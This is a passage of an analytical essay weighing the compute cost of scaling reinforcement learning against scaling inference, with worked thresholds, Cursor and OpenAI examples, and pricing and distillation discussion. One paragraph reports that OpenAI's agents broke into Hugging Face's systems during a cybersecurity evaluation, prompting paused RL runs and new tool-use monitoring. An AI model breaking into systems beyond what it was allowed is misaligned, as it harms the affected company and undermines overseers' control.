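| 0.01 | 10x | 1.09x | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 10,000x | 100x | 1.01 |
| 1 | 10x | 5.5x | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10,000x | about 5,000x | 101 |

The first row resembles the step from o1 to o3, where Ord suggests total training compute rose from about 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining. Any widely used model easily exceeds the threshold of 0.04, so the extra RL was well worth its compute, even if RL must be scaled up much more than inference to achieve the same gain.

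Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining (r = 1), it is less clear whether another tenfold increase is worthwhile. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on deploying their models than on training them. That puts D above 2, but not necessarily above the 4.2 needed to justify the increase. The 10,000x step would be worthwhile only for a model whose serving takes about 50 times as much compute as all its training so far.

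It would also be impossible for now, because xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and 5,000 times more training compute would require a billion of them for the same length of time. Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by November 2025 and that this at most doubled the total cost of training. He calculates that another millionfold increase would take five new data centres for every GPU in xAI's existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

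These thresholds assume that every query needs the improvement. If only the queries that account for 5% of serving compute need it, the developer can give extra inference to those alone, and the threshold for 10x at r = 1 rises from 4.2 to 83. A developer with a few demanding customers should therefore prefer extra inference up to a much higher threshold than one whose customers all want better answers.

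The calculation also treats all compute as equally expensive. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, because RL consists largely of generating text. At the midpoints, an operation in RL costs twice as much as one in pretraining. Serving a model also involves generating text, so the cost difference between RL and serving should be smaller than the difference between either one and pretraining.

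### How much RL developers use now

In June 2025, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that developers generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that spending on the two was about equal. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to equal spending but had not reached it.

Some developers have since gone past it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by scaling RL 20 times further than for its predecessor, Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining the base model. By Ord's rule, 20 times more RL is worth about 4.5 times more inference, so Composer 1 should match Composer 1.5 if it uses 4.5 times as many tokens. If it fell short even with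 a much larger token budget, that would support the critic.

Cursor reports that 85% of the compute for a later model, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is the pretraining of the base model, the additional training took 5.7 times as much compute as pretraining. Some of that training may not have been RL, so r is at most 5.7. If r is 5.7, 10 times more RL would take less compute than 3 times more inference only if serving took more than 24 times as much compute as pretraining.

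Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it did not have to pay for the pretraining. For such a company, doing 10 times more training on top of the open model means a training bill 10 times higher. For its next step, Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using 10 times more total compute, which covers pretraining as well as RL.

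The split is harder to establish for the largest general models. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to build Astra in its largest training run so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment. We can't work out RL's share from the number of GPUs or from this list.

SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. If so, the comparisons between o3 and GPT-5 are better evidence about RL than outsiders could otherwise assume, because both models share a base. It also says OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems and can scale pretraining again.

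OpenAI is still planning larger RL runs, though it has recently delayed some for safety reasons. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

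The plan shows that OpenAI expected the run to be worth its cost, which is some evidence against the view that RL has reached its useful limit. It doesn't show whether OpenAI expected a higher plateau, fewer tokens per answer or skills in new subjects. The new safeguards also make RL more expensive. OpenAI requires monitoring for all RL with tools on its more capable models, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

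### Dividing compute between RL and inference

Developers can scale both RL and inference. Ord suggested scaling inference by two orders of magnitude for every one of RL, for example 10,000 times more inference with 100 times more RL, so RL would take a shrinking share of compute. He said this ratio came from a simple calculation, which he did not show, and warned that serving costs complicate it because they recur and grow with the number of users.

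Including those costs gives a different answer. Let M be the target gain, expressed as a multiple of inference. If RL grows by a factor of R, inference has to grow by only M/√R. The combined cost is

rR + DM/√R

and it is lowest when the first term, RL compute, is half the second, serving compute. To keep that ratio, a developer has to multiply both by the same factor. RL then provides a third of the gain, compared with 20% on Ord's plan. The table shows total RL and serving compute for a developer that starts with r = 1 and D = 2.

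| Target | RL alone | Inference alone | Cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as 10x RL | 12 | 7.3 | 6.5 (2.2x of each) |
| As good as 10,000x RL | 10,002 | 201 | 65 (22x of each) |

In the 10x comparison, even the worst choice costs less than twice as much as the best. In the 10,000x comparison, RL alone costs about 150 times as much as the cheapest mix of RL and inference. Ord is therefore right that nobody should try to make the larger gain with RL alone, but inference alone also costs three times as much as the cheapest mix. His own ratio would cost about 86, a third more than that mix.

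Doubling or halving the RL in the mix that needs the least compute raises total compute by less than 15%, so developers don't need to know the best split precisely. Shen and colleagues similarly found that scores in their chess experiments hardly changed near the best split between pretraining and RL.

The formula assumes that the gains from RL and inference don't interfere with each other, but *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that RL with a fixed limit on answer length can improve accuracy within that limit while reducing what the model gains from more inference. Suppose such training adds 15 points at the inference budget used in training, but lowers the gain from each tenfold increase in inference from 30 points to 20. The newly trained model would then be 5 points ahead of the original at 10 times that budget and 5 points behind at 100 times.

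It is unclear how general the effect is, because only the paper's main comparison, on the AIME, repeats the training with three random seeds. The experiments suggest the effect depends a good deal on which answer lengths earn rewards during training. Training at several budgets, or keeping more of the long answers that succeed, might avoid the problem. If so, a developer that saves money by cutting off long answers in training may be giving up some of the benefit of long reasoning later.

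Another objection to Ord's split, raised by a reader of his essay, is that models can learn some skills only through RL, because natural text contains too few examples of them. Suppose the best split for skills that a model can learn with or without RL gives RL only 5% of training compute. The reader suggested that a developer might still use 70% for RL if the skills that require it are worth more. The reader also expected developers to run out of useful text for pretraining but to be able to keep adding compute to RL.

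These percentages were illustrations, but developers do seem to use RL this way. Epoch AI writes that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to subjects beyond mathematics and coding, rather than pushing it as far as possible in those two. Ten times more RL may therefore mean training on ten times as many kinds of task, and the benefit of that can't be predicted from a curve measured on the AIME.

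### When the target is above the old plateau

The square-root rule does not hold near a plateau. The table shows how much more inference compute the two invented models that now score 20% would each need to reach a higher score.

| Target score | Plateau of 100% | Plateau of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5x | 3.2x |
| 50% | 10x | 46x |
| 55% | 14x | about 170x |
| 59% | 18x | about 2,800x |
| 70% | 41x | no amount is enough |

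If matching the extra RL takes I times more inference, whatever I may be, more RL is cheaper when

D > r(R − 1)/(I − 1)

With r = 1 and 10,000 times more RL, Ord's rule implies that I is 100, which gives a threshold of 101. The threshold falls to 10 if I is 1,000, and approaches zero as I grows without limit. Beyond the plateau, the developer has no inference option to compare with the extra RL, so they have to estimate what the new capability is worth.

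For example, suppose a further RL run would cost $1 billion and enable a model to do a kind of job that people charge $1,000 to do. If the developer can charge $150 per job and inference costs $50 per job, it needs 10 million jobs to recover the cost. The exchange rate for easier tasks doesn't affect this calculation. But if the run raises the plateau only from 60% to 62%, there may be few new jobs to sell.

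The cost of inference still matters in this example. If inference cost $200 per job, the developer would lose money by charging $150, however capable the model was.

### Whether customers will pay

Ord doubts that most customers will pay for much more inference. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for a subscription, and he puts the upper limit for most people in the near future at about $10 a day. That is $3,650 a year, far more than they spend on a computer and a phone. If people came to spend as much on AI as on owning a car, the limit might be $30 a day.

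If prices rise in proportion to inference, using 3 times as much would cost such a consumer about $3 a day, which is within Ord's limit, while 100 times as much would cost $100 a day, far above it. Ord argues that earlier increases in training compute could pay for themselves by bringing in more users and queries. That doesn't work for inference, because each additional user and query also adds to the cost.

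The critic expects that if RL enables models to do longer and more complex tasks, users will pay more because those tasks are worth more. Ord replied that businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much per query in some fields, such as coding, but he was sceptical even there.

OpenAI's own researchers now use inference on that scale. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges outside developers, about 600 times the consumer's $1. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

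This supports the critic's view that very large inference bills make sense for some jobs. But the researchers don't pay these bills themselves, and list prices can exceed what the compute costs OpenAI. The work may also improve OpenAI's next models, a benefit ordinary customers don't get. The figures also don't show how much of the increase came from doing more work rather than using more inference on each task, and Ord's doubts are about inference per task.

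### How long the cost stays high

Even if customers won't pay for 100 times more inference today, the capability it buys may soon become affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two years.

By this estimate, users could get 3 times as much inference for the same money after 6 to 9 months, and 100 times as much after 2 to 3 years. Ord assumed slower progress, about half an order of magnitude a year. Even on his figures, consumers could get 100 times as much after two years by immediately raising their spending from $1 to $10 a day, because costs would also fall tenfold. He said that needing only 100 times more inference would not have much impact, and that the real problem would be needing 1,000 or 1,000,000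 times more. The economic case for worry is therefore stronger for the much larger steps in his essay than for the 10,000x comparison.

Costs fall because smaller models learn to match older, larger ones, models reach the same answers with fewer tokens, and chips and the software that runs the models become more efficient. Token use can fall faster than cost. GPT-5.2 needed far fewer tokens than o4-mini for the same FrontierMath score, but each token cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 in the eight months between the two models. That is a factor of about 5 per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

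Epoch AI also thinks the fall may slow. Models below some size may be unable to do general work as agents, however they are trained. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle, and tend to do better on benchmarks than their other abilities would suggest.

Cheaper inference doesn't necessarily favour inference over RL, because much of the cost of RL also comes from generating text. If the cost of both falls by the same factor, the threshold D > r(√R + 1) doesn't change. A lower price also doesn't take an old model past its plateau. Part of the fall in cost comes from replacing old models with better-trained ones, so the fall isn't evidence that the old models could have reached the same level.

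### Turning inference into training data

Developers can also run a lot of inference once and use the results to train a model that needs less of it. They collect many attempts by one model at a set of problems, keep the best answers, and train another model to produce such answers directly.

Tang and colleagues used this method between two stages of RL on their trillion-parameter model. The first stage had made its reasoning very long, partly because the training gave more weight to longer answers. They then:

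1. had the RL-trained model answer each question several times,
2. kept the shortest correct answer,
3. asked the model to remove any parts of it that it considered redundant, and
4. trained the original base model on the shortened answers.

The new model kept the reasoning ability but wrote much more concisely. It was also a more stable starting point for the next stage of RL, in which Tang and colleagues changed the training rule to stop giving longer answers more weight.

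A hypothetical example shows how much this can save. A model that makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, produces a trillion tokens. A service that answers 100 million queries a day at the same length produces that many tokens daily. Generating the training data therefore takes as much compute as one day of serving, whereas making 100 attempts at every query would multiply each day's serving compute by 100.

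The process resembles AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to predict the moves that a much longer search selects. As with RL, practice on easier problems may also make harder ones solvable.

A model may never exceed its plateau however long it runs, but its selected answers can help train a successor with a higher plateau. This complicates the question of whether inference can replace RL, since RL also generates many attempts and strengthens the successful ones. The two methods may use similar amounts of compute for similar purposes, even if a developer calls the first inference scaling and the second RL scaling.

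Both methods depend on recognising good answers. If wrong answers get through the selection, training on them can make the next model repeat their mistakes.
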